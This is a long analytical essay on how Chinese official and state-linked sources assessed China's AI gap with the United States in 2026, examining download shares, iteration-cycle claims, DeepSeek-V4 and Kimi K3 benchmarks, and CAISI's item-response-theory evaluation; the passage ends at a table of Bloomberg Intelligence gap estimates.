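*Qiushi*, the journal that explains the Party's thinking to its officials, published two assessments of Chinese AI in 2026. The first, published on 30 April, was a survey of the industry by the journal's economics editors and CCID. The second, published on 15 May, was an article by Yu Xiaohui, the president of CAICT, on where the technology was heading. Both texts express confidence that China is catching up, but they describe its position as a stage on the official scale, a share of downloads or a number of "iteration cycles", all of which are hard to convert into a capability gap.

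### From running alongside to leading

In their survey, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) put Chinese AI as a whole in the first tier and at a critical moment for crossing from running alongside to leading (从并跑向领跑跨越). The science minister, Yin Hejun, had said in March that China was leading, but only in open-source models.

They also wrote that China's gap with the world's best in model performance, training efficiency and multimodal work kept narrowing, and that China had drawn level or taken the lead in some fields. Ministers had avoided this kind of statement. The journal's editors helped write the survey, so the admission carries more weight than one in an outside contributor's article, but less than one in a leader's speech.

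Training efficiency is an odd item on the list, because Chinese writers had treated it as what their companies did best since DeepSeek-V3. Read literally, the survey puts China behind the world's best in efficiency too. Guo and colleagues may have meant that, or they may just have listed three familiar terms together.

They supported their judgement of the models with three exact figures: China's share of open-model downloads, the number of Chinese models among the top ten open ones, and the price of using DeepSeek-V4. None of these figures measures how well a model performs. On performance, they said only that V4, then six days old, was comparable to the best in the world.

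The survey's method partly explains this. Guo and colleagues argued that traditional ways of assessing a technology were too narrow for AI, and proposed judging it by technical capability, industry size, inputs such as computing power and data, and use across the economy. These criteria are sensible for an economic assessment, but a country with no frontier model can score well on them, as it can on ISTIC's national index.

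Some of the evidence on AI use has little to do with AI. According to the survey, large companies in major industries had put 68.6 per cent of their key production processes under numerical control, in which a computer program guides the machine. Factories were doing this decades before ChatGPT. A more relevant example comes from a heavy equipment maker in Shandong, where engineers used to take weeks to plan the production of a new item and now finish within 72 hours using a large model. This shows only that the model is good enough for the factory.

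### Industry size, chips and data

CCID had called China first-tier before. *人工智能将迎来进一步升级跃迁* (2026), its outlook for the year, gave China that label after listing an industry worth more than 900 billion yuan, over 5,300 companies and over 400 state-certified specialised small firms. The label therefore rested on the size of the industry. The outlook is an uncertain guide even to size, because the market researchers it quotes expect China's AI market to grow by between 30.6 and 47.1 per cent a year. After five years, the market would be nearly four times as large at the lower rate and nearly seven times as large at the higher one.

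In the outlook, CCID's analysts cited a forecast by the firm Precedence Research that the world AI market would reach $757.58 billion in 2025. Guo and colleagues wrote in *Qiushi* that the market had reached exactly that figure, without naming a source. A forecast is unlikely to be accurate to the nearest ten million dollars, so they probably reported it as an actual result.

CCID was cautious about chips at first. Xinhua reported in December 2025 that the institute expected Chinese chips to be used at scale "in some scenarios" (部分场景) during 2026, which implies that many users still depended on foreign chips. Four months later, the *Qiushi* survey credited China with a significant scale advantage in both computing power and data.

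As evidence of China's computing power, Guo and colleagues cited 42 clusters of at least 10,000 chips each and a national total of 1,882 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). They ranked this total only "among" the world's highest. At the minimum size, 42 clusters would hold 420,000 chips, fewer than the 550,000 that xAI planned for the first stage of its Colossus 2 cluster. Many of the Chinese clusters are probably larger, but chips spread over 42 sites are much harder to use for a single training run.

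The survey reports more than 100,000 high-quality datasets totaling 890 petabytes, or 310 times the digital holdings of the National Library of China. The label "high-quality" may be too generous. In a January report, CAICT said it had assessed datasets at several companies owned by the central government and found repeated content, material unrelated to the business, spelling mistakes and errors of logic. These datasets were for particular industries, so the flaws matter more for the prospects of AI in factories and banks than for general-purpose models.

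The survey acknowledges problems and challenges in a separate part. Other state-linked writers described weaknesses in terms that fit poorly with an advantage of scale. In May, Diao Qian of Xinhua's economic information service wrote that the core links of the hardware supply chain still needed to improve. An August article in CCID's trade newspaper, China Electronics News (2026), more bluntly described some technologies as still at the chasing stage (追跑), computing power as insufficient and "factor support" (要素支撑) as relatively limited. Guo and colleagues had used the same term as the heading for their claim of a "strategic leap" in computing power and data.

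### Catching up in one or two cycles

Yu (2026), in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, measured China's progress in iteration cycles, the time between one version of a model and the next. Yu wrote that leading Chinese companies and research teams could often match and surpass key technologies (追平与超越) within one or two cycles. Citing CAICT's monitoring, Yu also wrote that the cycle for top models had shrunk from months to weeks since 2024.

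Yu measures China's lag in cycles, so the lag in months depends on how long a cycle is, which is very uncertain. The table shows what Yu's claim would mean for three cycle lengths. The last column converts Epoch AI's estimate of China's average lag, seven months, into cycles.

| Length of one cycle | One or two cycles | A seven-month lag in cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | Six months to a year | About 1 |
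| Two to three months | Two to six months | Between 2 and 4 |
| Three weeks | Three to six weeks | About 10 |

If a cycle lasts six months, Yu's claim agrees with Epoch AI's. If it lasts three weeks, Yu's claim puts China far closer to the frontier than Epoch AI does, and closer than the three to six months that the American officials David Sacks and Scott Bessent had suggested. A lag measured in cycles can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If cycles shrink from six months to three weeks while China stays seven months behind, its lag grows from about one cycle to about ten.

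DeepSeek-R1 is a useful test of Yu's claim because it is the best-known case of a Chinese company catching up quickly. It came out about four months after the preview of OpenAI's o1. That gap is less than one cycle if a cycle lasts six months, at most two if it lasts two or three months, and about six if it lasts three weeks. R1 therefore supports the claim only if a cycle lasts for months.

Chinese companies' cycles seem to last months. Yang Zhilin, the head of Moonshot AI, told CCTV in July 2026 that the company's cycle had fallen from half a year to two or three months. CAICT's "weeks" could still be right if it refers to the whole field rather than one company. Five developers that each release a model every 15 weeks, evenly spaced, would together release one every three weeks. But "one or two cycles" would then be the time it takes two rival companies to release models, which doesn't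 show how long a Chinese team needs to respond.

The rate of acceleration also depends on what counts as an iteration. Yu's example from the early days is a classic program for recognising objects in images, which took two years to go from one version to the next. Companies now release small updates between major versions, so counting major versions at the start and every update at the end produces a very steep acceleration. In the sentence that gives the cycle as weeks, Yu also describes models growing from millions of parameters to trillions, as though this too had happened since 2024, but GPT-3 had already reached 175 billion in 2020. Yu was evidently sketching a long trend rather than reporting a measurement.

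Another difficulty is that Yu wrote about key technologies, not whole models. A team can reproduce a technique and still have a weaker model, and CAICT's own tests had found a clear gap in reasoning a year after R1. A company that matches a technology after one cycle is still one cycle behind if its rival has moved on. Only the word "overtake" rules out a permanent lag. If Chinese teams regularly overtook the leaders within two cycles, the lead should often change hands. Stanford's reading of the Arena votes fits that pattern, but Epoch AI's index does not.

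CAICT could settle much of this by publishing its monitoring data. It could list important techniques with the date each first appeared in an American model and the date a Chinese model first matched it. The list would show the lag in months and the frequency described as "often".

Yu argued that the scaling law still broadly holds, but that each addition of resources now brings a smaller improvement, so more efficient methods matter more. Yu cited DeepSeek, which had reached top performance at low cost through open-source engineering. The price of running mainstream models had fallen by 99 per cent in three years, which had led people to use them for more things. Yu called the result a paradox, because cheaper AI can increase total spending on it. CCID's memo of April 2025 had presented DeepSeek as a second path for developers short of computing power. By Yu's reasoning, a country that takes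 that path may end up needing more chips.

### Where the 17.1 per cent came from

Guo and colleagues wrote that Chinese open-source models accounted for 17.1 per cent of global downloads in 2025. In January, CAICT had given the same figure as the highest share Chinese open models had reached in any month. The highest monthly share can equal the share for the whole year only if the share was the same every month, so at least one of the two descriptions is very probably wrong.

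The figure comes from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from MIT, Hugging Face and other institutions. They used Hugging Face's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted no more than one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. That left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

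Some software repeatedly downloads old models automatically, without anyone using them. Longpre and colleagues therefore also produced a ranking for the most recent year that covered only models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Chinese developers had 17.1 per cent of those downloads and American developers 15.8 per cent. Since 2020, counting only downloads in each model's first year, American developers had 27.5 per cent and Chinese developers 6.3 per cent.

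So the 17.1 per cent is a share for new models on one website over a year that ended in August, not a monthly peak or a figure for 2025. *Qiushi* was closer to the original than CAICT, since it at least treated the figure as covering a year.

Early coverage dropped the word "new". OODA Loop's *China leapfrogs US in global market for open AI models* quotes a news report that mentions "new Chinese-made open models", but omits "new" from its own one-line summary just below. CGTN's *China overtakes U.S. in global open-source AI model market* (2025) uses the phrase "global downloads over the past year". Western readers made the same mistake. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, an article about the Stanford study by Meinhardt and colleagues, gives 17.1 per cent as the Chinese share of "all downloads".

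Longpre and colleagues' ranking includes image, video and speech generators as well as language models. DeepSeek-R1 was the most downloaded new model, with 2.8 per cent, followed by a re-upload of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together had 14.2 per cent, most of the Chinese total, so that total reflects the popularity of two developers more than the breadth of Chinese AI.

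China's 1.3-point lead over the United States is also fragile, because 57.6 per cent of the downloads belonged to individuals or international groups without a clear country. One such group, which repackages other developers' models to run on ordinary computers, alone accounted for 16.4 per cent. If repackaged models were credited to their original developers, the national shares could change a lot.

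Other counts produce much higher shares for China:

| Source | China | United States | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | 17.1% | 15.8% | New models of all kinds, strict count |
| The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* | 44.2% | 27.9% | Popular new models |
| Hugging Face (2026) | 41% | Less than China | Downloads in the past year |

The Decoder's 44.2 per cent represents 2.7 billion downloads, more than Longpre and colleagues counted for all countries in five years. The figure probably comes from the study's public dashboard, which uses cruder data that include repeated downloads. Hugging Face also reported that about half of all downloads went to models without a clear country. If that half and China's 41 per cent were shares of the same total, less than a tenth would remain for the United States and all other countries, so the two figures must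 be shares of different totals.

*Qiushi* printed the least flattering of the available shares and described it wrongly. If Guo and colleagues had only wanted to impress, they could have used one more than twice as large. The figure seems more likely to have been copied from one text to the next without anyone going back to the study.

### Leading among open models

The survey also claims that eight of the world's top ten open models are Chinese. Guo and colleagues attributed this to "recent statistics", and CCTV repeated it 11 weeks later, in July, also without naming a source. Neither explained whether the models were ranked by downloads, test scores or users' votes. If top models really change within weeks, the ranking would probably have changed between the two reports.

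The claim is nevertheless believable. On the leaderboard that Meinhardt and colleagues examined, 22 Chinese releases beat the best American open-weight model, so a top ten with two foreign models would even understate the Chinese lead. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) studied about 1,500 of the main open language models, excluding image generators. It looked separately at downloads, models built on other models, use through online services and performance, and concluded that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then extended their lead.

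Another popular indicator is the number of derivatives, the models that people make by adapting an existing one. The Decoder's article on the Stanford study puts China's share of them at 63 per cent. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, more than for any other model family. Making a derivative takes more effort than downloading a model, so it is better evidence that someone found the original useful. But some derivatives are merely compressed copies, which can take little effort to make, and a model that comes in many small sizes will attract more derivatives than a stronger one that only a data centre can run.

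Official totals have grown quickly. Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026) reported an industry ministry official's July 2026 figure of more than 10 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese open models. That is over four times what Longpre and colleagues counted for the whole world up to August 2025. Some of the difference must be real growth, but looser counting and additional websites probably account for much of it. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), published by China's trade promotion council (CCPIT), compares developers on Hugging Face alone. Qwen had about 2.045 billion downloads there in 2026, Google 418 million and Meta 227 million. This comparison is fairer because it uses a single site, and Qwen's lead is too large for counting errors to explain.

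These figures show what developers choose when they want a model they can run and alter themselves. Quality is only one reason, and Luong attributes the rapid spread of Chinese models to their openness and low prices. Downloads also don't measure use well, because a cloud company may download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while a student may download ten models and soon delete them.

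Download and derivative counts on Hugging Face cannot rank Chinese open models against the closed American ones, which have neither, however capable they are. CCID's own researchers described the American strategy in *智能经济的十大新兴赛道* (2026), published in the institute's newspaper two weeks after the *Qiushi* survey. They wrote that OpenAI had gone from open to closed, and that Google released only its lightweight Gemma models while keeping its core capabilities closed. Qwen's five-to-one lead over Google in downloads therefore covers only the models that Google chose to release openly.

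Suppose there are two countries, Arden and Belmar. Arden's six best models are all closed, and Belmar's best model, an open one, ranks seventh in the world. Belmar could still hold eight of the top ten places among open models, and newspapers in both countries could honestly report that figure. The real rankings on Arena in March 2026 followed a roughly similar pattern.

Adoption may still affect capability later. Luong describes a loop in which wide use helps developers improve their models, which then attract more users. Guo and colleagues took this argument further, writing that the country with the most uses for AI and the most feedback from its industries would decide how the world uses the technology. Their forecast may prove right, but it is about influence, which China could gain with models that are cheap, open and some months behind.

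## DeepSeek-V4: conflicting estimates of one model

The *Qiushi* survey rated DeepSeek-V4 higher than DeepSeek itself did. On 24 April 2026 the company put its new model three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. Six days later the survey called V4 comparable to the world's best models, and on 1 May the US government's testing centre, CAISI, put it about eight months behind. The three assessments appeared within eight days, so progress on either side can't explain why they differ.

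### DeepSeek's own estimate

V4-Pro, the larger of the two versions, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion at a time. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, described V4-Pro at its highest reasoning setting as the best open model so far. It reported that the model reasoned better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard tests but fell "marginally short" of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and inferred a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months" from these results. The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* quoted that figure when the model came out.

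The estimate is close to what OpenAI's release dates suggest. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 about two months before V4. A model that beats GPT-5.2 and narrowly loses to GPT-5.4 is between two and five months behind. DeepSeek's range, which covers only reasoning, puts V4 slightly further behind.

DeepSeek's reported results are also modest. DeepSeek compared V4-Pro with three American and two other Chinese models on 22 tests. V4-Pro came first on three, two of them in programming and one in mathematics. American models came first on 17 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 on the other two. V4-Pro was furthest behind on Apex, a set of hard mathematics problems, where it solved 38 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 61 per cent. On a test of factual knowledge, it scored 58 per cent to Gemini's 76.

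V4-Pro led the other open models on most of the tests, but Kimi K2.6 beat it on four. One was GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, on which Kimi scored 90.5 and V4-Pro 90.1. DeepSeek's researchers nevertheless wrote that V4-Pro did marginally better than Kimi on GPQA.

The table leaves out GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released only hours before V4 (Yicai Global, *China’s DeepSeek Unveils New AI Model Just Hours After OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 Release*).

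### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI, which belongs to the US Department of Commerce, estimated the lag in four steps:

1. It ran V4 Pro on cloud servers, with the settings DeepSeek recommends, on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It had committed itself to this set of tests in advance.
2. It combined the results with those of other models, which gave it data on 35 models and 16 benchmarks.
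3. It used a statistical model to estimate the ability of every AI model and the difficulty of every task.
4. It looked for the American model that had first reached V4's ability, and counted the months since that model's release.

The statistical model comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. If a student of ability θ attempts a question of difficulty δ, the chance of a correct answer is

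1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

The chance of a correct answer is one half when ability equals difficulty, and rises as ability exceeds difficulty. A student who answers 70 per cent of an easy exam correctly may be weaker than one who answers 50 per cent of a hard exam correctly. The method accounts for difficulty, so CAISI can compare AI models that were not all given the same tests.

CAISI scores models on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93 per cent of the time. If V4 Pro succeeds one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should succeed six times in ten. CAISI's scores are not comparable with Arena's, which predict users' votes.

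CAISI found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a little over eight months before DeepSeek released V4 in late April 2026. CAISI's table of scores does not include GPT-5, so the comparison is based on CAISI's estimates of the two models' abilities.

The margin of error on V4's rating is 28 points either way. If GPT-5's rating was also about 800, the best American rating rose by roughly 55 points a month up to the release of GPT-5.5, so 28 points correspond to about two weeks of progress. The choice of tests affects the estimated gap much more than this margin does.

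A lag in months also doesn't reflect the leader's progress since it passed the follower's present level. GPT-5.5, released only hours before V4, led it by 460 points in CAISI's table. Without GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the table would have been Opus 4.6, with a lead of 199 points. The lag would still have been eight months, because GPT-5.5 did not change the date when an American model first reached V4's level.

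### Level in mathematics, far behind in hacking

V4's position varied greatly from one area to another. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved in CAISI's tests.

| Area | Test | Public tasks? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Yes | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | Yes | 81 | 79 | 74 |
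| Software engineering | PortBench | No | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | Yes | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | Yes | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | No | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | Yes | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | Yes | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | Yes | 99 | 94 | 96 |

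The three models are nearly level in mathematics, but every score is above 90 per cent, so these tests are close to saturation. V4 did much worse than the American models on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which has 285 hacking challenges, on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and on PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another language. CAISI estimated the hacking score from only some of the challenges.

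CAISI weighted the areas equally, and the tests equally within each area. If that applies to the nine tests V4 took, the hacking challenges and the puzzles each count for a fifth of the result and PortBench for a tenth. Those three tests therefore make up half of the result, while the three mathematics tests together make up a fifth. Another reasonable weighting could have produced a shorter lag.

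The statistical model also assumes that each AI model has a single ability, so it can't represent one that nearly equals GPT-5.5 in mathematics but is much worse at hacking. CAISI partly dealt with this problem in July, when it tested a newer Chinese model from Zhipu, now called Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) estimated cybersecurity ability separately. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months. In cybersecurity it matched Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months.

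*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic doubt about the method, pointing out that statisticians developed the standard tools for human exams, which have many more test-takers and far fewer questions than AI benchmarks. CAISI's 35 models would be very few test-takers for such an exam. CAISI chose the simplest version of the theory, which has fewer quantities to estimate, and reported that it predicted results well.

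### Hidden tests and an interested tester

On the seven tests with public tasks, V4 beat Opus 4.6 four times and lost three times. On the other two, it lost by 16 and 17 points. A forum user called ollin, commenting on a post titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, suggested that CAISI's results might mean DeepSeek had tuned V4 to the public benchmarks, leaving it less capable on unfamiliar tasks. ollin's less charitable reading was that the US government had found that US models did best on tests only the US government could run.

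Hidden tests, like Fangsheng's secret questions, guard against contamination. But the pattern in V4's results could also come from difficulty, since both hidden tests are hard enough for the models' scores to differ. Compared with Opus 4.6, V4 did nearly as badly on the hacking challenges as on the hidden tests. ollin took those challenges to be private, but CAISI describes them as public.

American companies may also have more opportunity to see the hidden questions. CAISI runs Chinese open-weight models on servers it controls, but it has to send questions to closed American models through commercial services. There is no sign that any of these companies trained on the questions.

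Outsiders can check most of CAISI's work, because V4's weights and seven of the nine tests are public. CAISI also checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's own GPQA result.

On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test in which models fix problems in real software, DeepSeek reported a virtual tie, with 80.6 per cent for V4 and 80.8 for Opus 4.6. CAISI measured 74 and 79. The likely cause of the difference is the set-up, which includes the tools a model can use and the amount of text it may process. Contamination can't explain it, because both comparisons used the same public benchmark. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other testers'. V4 scored almost seven points lower in CAISI's test than in DeepSeek's, while Opus 4.6 scored less than two points lower.

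The US government has an obvious interest in the outcome. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's earlier models in 2025, it wrote that they trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and warned of possible risks to US national security. But it has also published findings that don't favor American companies. In November 2025, CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking a sign of "growing depth" in China's AI sector, and in July 2026 it judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the world's most capable open-weight model when it was released.

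The best reason to take CAISI's result seriously is that CAICT had already found an obvious gap in reasoning ability between US and Chinese models, even though its ministry would have preferred the opposite result. CAICT tested the models of late 2025, not V4, but its findings weigh against Ollin's suspicion that a Chinese-led test would contradict CAISI.

### Whether the gap was growing

CAISI writes that the American frontier "tends to lead the PRC frontier by roughly 8 months", which suggests a fairly steady lag. It does not claim in its text that the gap is widening, but some readers thought it had found this. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* attributed that view to CAISI, apparently because of the trend lines in CAISI's chart.

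The chart implies a growing gap if the American trend line is steeper. But CAISI fitted straight lines to the few models that had set a new national record, so a single very strong model at the end, such as GPT-5.5, can steepen a line considerably. The Decoder contrasted the chart with an Artificial Analysis index that showed a roughly constant gap, and remarked that CAISI probably had its own political agenda.

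CAISI's July estimate of the lag was shorter, at six months, probably in part because CAISI had by then dropped abstract reasoning puzzles, one of V4's worst areas. On seven of the eight tests that both models took, GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4, and on the hacking challenges it scored seven points higher. Those are small gains for a model that CAISI matched with an American release four months later than V4's equivalent. Other measures moved faster. In October, 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that V4's successor, V4.1 Flash, had cut the gap on one benchmark to 3 per cent.

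### "Under 1 per cent" of the price

In *Qiushi*, Guo and colleagues put V4's price at less than 1 per cent of GPT-5.5's. They did not say which version of V4 or which type of price they meant, and developers charge different rates for input, the text a model reads, and output, the text it writes. CAISI lists DeepSeek's prices for V4 Pro as $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens. That output price would be less than 1 per cent of GPT-5.5's only if OpenAI charged more than $348 per million output tokens.

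The news article *DeepSeek-V4 arrives with near state-of-the-art intelligence* gave a very different estimate, putting V4's cost at a sixth of GPT-5.5's, or about 17 per cent. Guo and colleagues may have used the price of the smaller Flash version, or V4 Pro's special rate of $0.0145 for input that DeepSeek's system has recently processed and stored. That rate is under 1 per cent of any price above $1.45, but it applies to only part of what a customer pays for.

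*China Electronics News*, CCID's own newspaper, was more careful than the survey CCID had written with *Qiushi*. On 29 May, after DeepSeek permanently cut V4-Pro's price by 75 per cent, the newspaper put the model's cost at "one part in several tens" (几十分之一) of the cost of foreign models such as GPT and Claude. This agrees well with the earlier estimate of one sixth, which a 75 per cent cut would reduce to one twenty-fourth, or about 4 per cent.

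Even an accurate price per token does not give the cost of a task, because some models need many more tokens than others. CAISI therefore compared the full cost of tasks solved by both V4 and GPT-5.4 mini, an American model with a similar ability rating of 749. V4 was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more than GPT-5.4 mini's. If the 75 per cent cut applied to all of V4's token prices, V4 would have been cheaper on all seven tests, at between about an eighth and a third of GPT-5.4 mini's cost.

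V4 therefore does have a price advantage, but at launch it was moderate compared with an American model of similar ability. The *Qiushi* survey made the advantage look much larger by comparing V4's price with that of GPT-5.5, a much stronger and more expensive model that the survey called comparable.

### What Chinese outlets passed on

On the day of release, CGTN (2026) told its foreign audience that, according to DeepSeek, V4-Pro had reached the highest level among open models and was on par with leading closed ones "in several areas". DeepSeek's results support that wording. CGTN also emphasized V4's support for Huawei's chips, which matters for China's independence from Nvidia but not for how V4 compares with GPT-5.5.

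Global Times' *China's DeepSeek unveils latest V4 model with 1M context and flagship reasoning* (2026) quoted Chen Jing, vice president of a research institute for technology and strategy, as saying that V4 led the industry in cost-performance. A model can lead in cost-performance while trailing the frontier by eight months. Yicai Global credited V4 with leading agent performance among open models, but DeepSeek's technical report had only put it on par with Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in such work.

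These reports and the *Qiushi* survey came out before CAISI's evaluation. *China Electronics News* published its article on 29 May, four weeks after the evaluation, but did not mention CAISI. The reporter, Chen Cun, covered V4-Pro mainly in terms of prices and investment. Chen wrote, without citing any test as evidence, that technical abilities were gradually levelling out (逐渐拉平) and that, although gaps between models remained, it had become hard for any of them to crush the rest.

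Chen wrote that most users now preferred to get a lot done for little money, and that model companies advertised less about whose model was strongest. Chen did not dispute CAISI's numbers or motives, but if Chen is right, DeepSeek would lose few customers by being eight months behind. That is plausible for everyday work, but less so for tasks that V4 solves one time in ten and GPT-5.5 six times in ten.

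According to the same article, a model company that charges low prices can lose more money as it gains users, because every request uses computing power. DeepSeek had long refused outside investment, but by May it was reportedly negotiating its first funding round, at a valuation of about $45 billion.

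## Kimi K3 and the claim of a 3 per cent gap, July to December 2026

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 became the highest-ranked Chinese model in July 2026, three months after DeepSeek-V4, and published figures for the gap soon fell to new lows. On 9 October *China Daily* reported that the gap had narrowed to around 3 per cent, a figure based on scores from a single benchmark. Less than three weeks later, the best Chinese model scored 21 per cent below the best American one on a harder set of tests.

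### Third in July, ninth in September

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them at a time, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). At launch, Moonshot AI published 35 rows of results, some of which repeat a test with extra tools. K3 came first in 7 rows and tied for first in another. Claude Fable 5 led in 20 and GPT 5.6 Sol in 7. K3 was furthest behind on Humanity's Last Exam, where it answered 43.5 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 53.3 per cent for Fable 5.

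These results are fairly believable for a company's tests of its own model. Moonshot AI conceded a "noticeable gap in user experience" with the two American models, and K3 did not win any of the three Moonshot-designed tests in the table. However, the comparison may favour K3, because the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 could answer requests that Fable 5 refused, possibly lowering Fable 5's scores.

The independent testing company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world in July. By mid-September it was ninth, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). It fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models. Any statement about the gap that relied on K3's July ranking was therefore out of date within two months.

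Moonshot AI charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, more than four times DeepSeek's launch price for V4 Pro. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that K3, unlike R1, did not sell at a discount to American models.

An early description of K3 on the Beijing city government's website, Beijing Fabu's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*, emphasised the model's size, although size does not determine how capable a model is. Chow (2026) instead emphasised the gap with the United States, writing in the *South China Morning Post* article *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks" after new models from Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The article disclosed that Alibaba owns the newspaper.

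### Three assessments in one week of August

On 7 August China Electronics News published the article in which Huang Zhuo and Zhou Ding described some Chinese technologies as still catching up and computing power as insufficient. Huang and Zhou work at Peking University and its institute for computing and the digital economy in Changsha. CCID runs the newspaper, but the article is not a CCID finding.

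Huang and Zhou wrote that the United States led in basic research and original technology, and that China's greatest strength was in using AI. They listed restricted access to high-end chips first among the industry's problems. They still considered China's AI computing power short, although they reported that it had reached 2,185 exaflops, 16 per cent more than the figure in the *Qiushi* survey of April.

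Elsewhere, the same article praised K3's size and put the prices of some Chinese models, including GLM and DeepSeek, at less than 1 per cent of those of comparable foreign products. Huang and Zhou also claimed that China was level or ahead in several fields.

Three days later, *China Daily* ran an opinion piece by Xiao Qian on the growing perception that China was "no longer merely catching up". The piece gives no measurement of the gap and mostly argues that rankings matter less than whether China and the United States can cooperate on safety and share the benefits of AI with poorer countries. Such perceptions can outlast the ranking that produced them, and K3 ranked ninth five weeks after the article appeared.

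Cai Cuihong, a specialist in American studies at Fudan University, discussed K3 in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview that Fudan posted in English on 12 August. Cai said the model showed that the gap was narrowing, but noted that Moonshot AI admitted to trailing the strongest closed American models. Cai also called advanced chips China's most conspicuous bottleneck. Cai said American pressure might force Chinese companies to improve, but could also entrench the gap if they responded with duplicate projects and poor substitutes.

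The writers' purposes explain the difference between the first two articles better than their audiences do. Huang and Zhou were recommending public investment in computing power and research, so they had to show what was missing, while Xiao was arguing for cooperation between two leading powers. Cai's interview also admitted weakness, and foreign readers could read it in English, so such admissions were not reserved for readers in China.

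### The argument that a slowdown would contain China

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down for the sake of safety. *Global Times* asked several Chinese experts about the proposal, and the Russian state outlet Sputnik republished the article as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). The experts argued that American companies asking for a slowdown and American officials rejecting one both wanted to preserve the US lead.

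Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that companies were using the idea to stop competitors from closing the gap, and predicted that none of them would slow down. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose enormous investments had not yet given them an overwhelming advantage.

The experts' explanation fits some of what Amodei asked for. According to the article, he also wanted the US government to tighten controls on chip exports to China and to act against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. Both measures would slow Chinese companies in particular. But a slowdown by American companies would give their Chinese competitors time to catch up, which Amodei called the "toughest dilemma" of the proposal. The explanation fits the slowdown only if Ma was right that the American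 companies would not carry it out.

The article again presented Stanford's 2.7 per cent as the "overall" gap, and used it to argue that Americans had reason to be anxious. The figure is weak evidence of their motives, because a country with a large lead might want to protect it too. The article also quoted the American bank JPMorgan as saying that the United States "still leads in capability" while China competed on cost and openness.

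Officials who commented that month avoided the size of the gap. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, responded to the slowdown debate by calling for open and inclusive development and warning against fear-mongering. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had already named Claude and GPT in an article on the dangers of AI. According to ABC News, Chen gave them as examples of how AI could make it easier to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Chen treated American models as capable enough to threaten China, but ABC's account includes no comparison with Chinese models.

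### Whose 3 per cent it is

The figure of 3 per cent belongs to Bloomberg Intelligence, whose analyst Robert Lea published it on 5 October, after DeepSeek had released V4.1 Flash in September. It continues the series that Bloomberg Intelligence had reported in July:

| Period | Gap | When reported |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 months before the 2026 narrowing | 10 to 15% on average | July |
| Early 2026 | 15% | October |
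| May 2026 | 9% | July and October |
| June 2026 | 6% | July |
| After V4.1 Flash, September 2026 | 3% | October |

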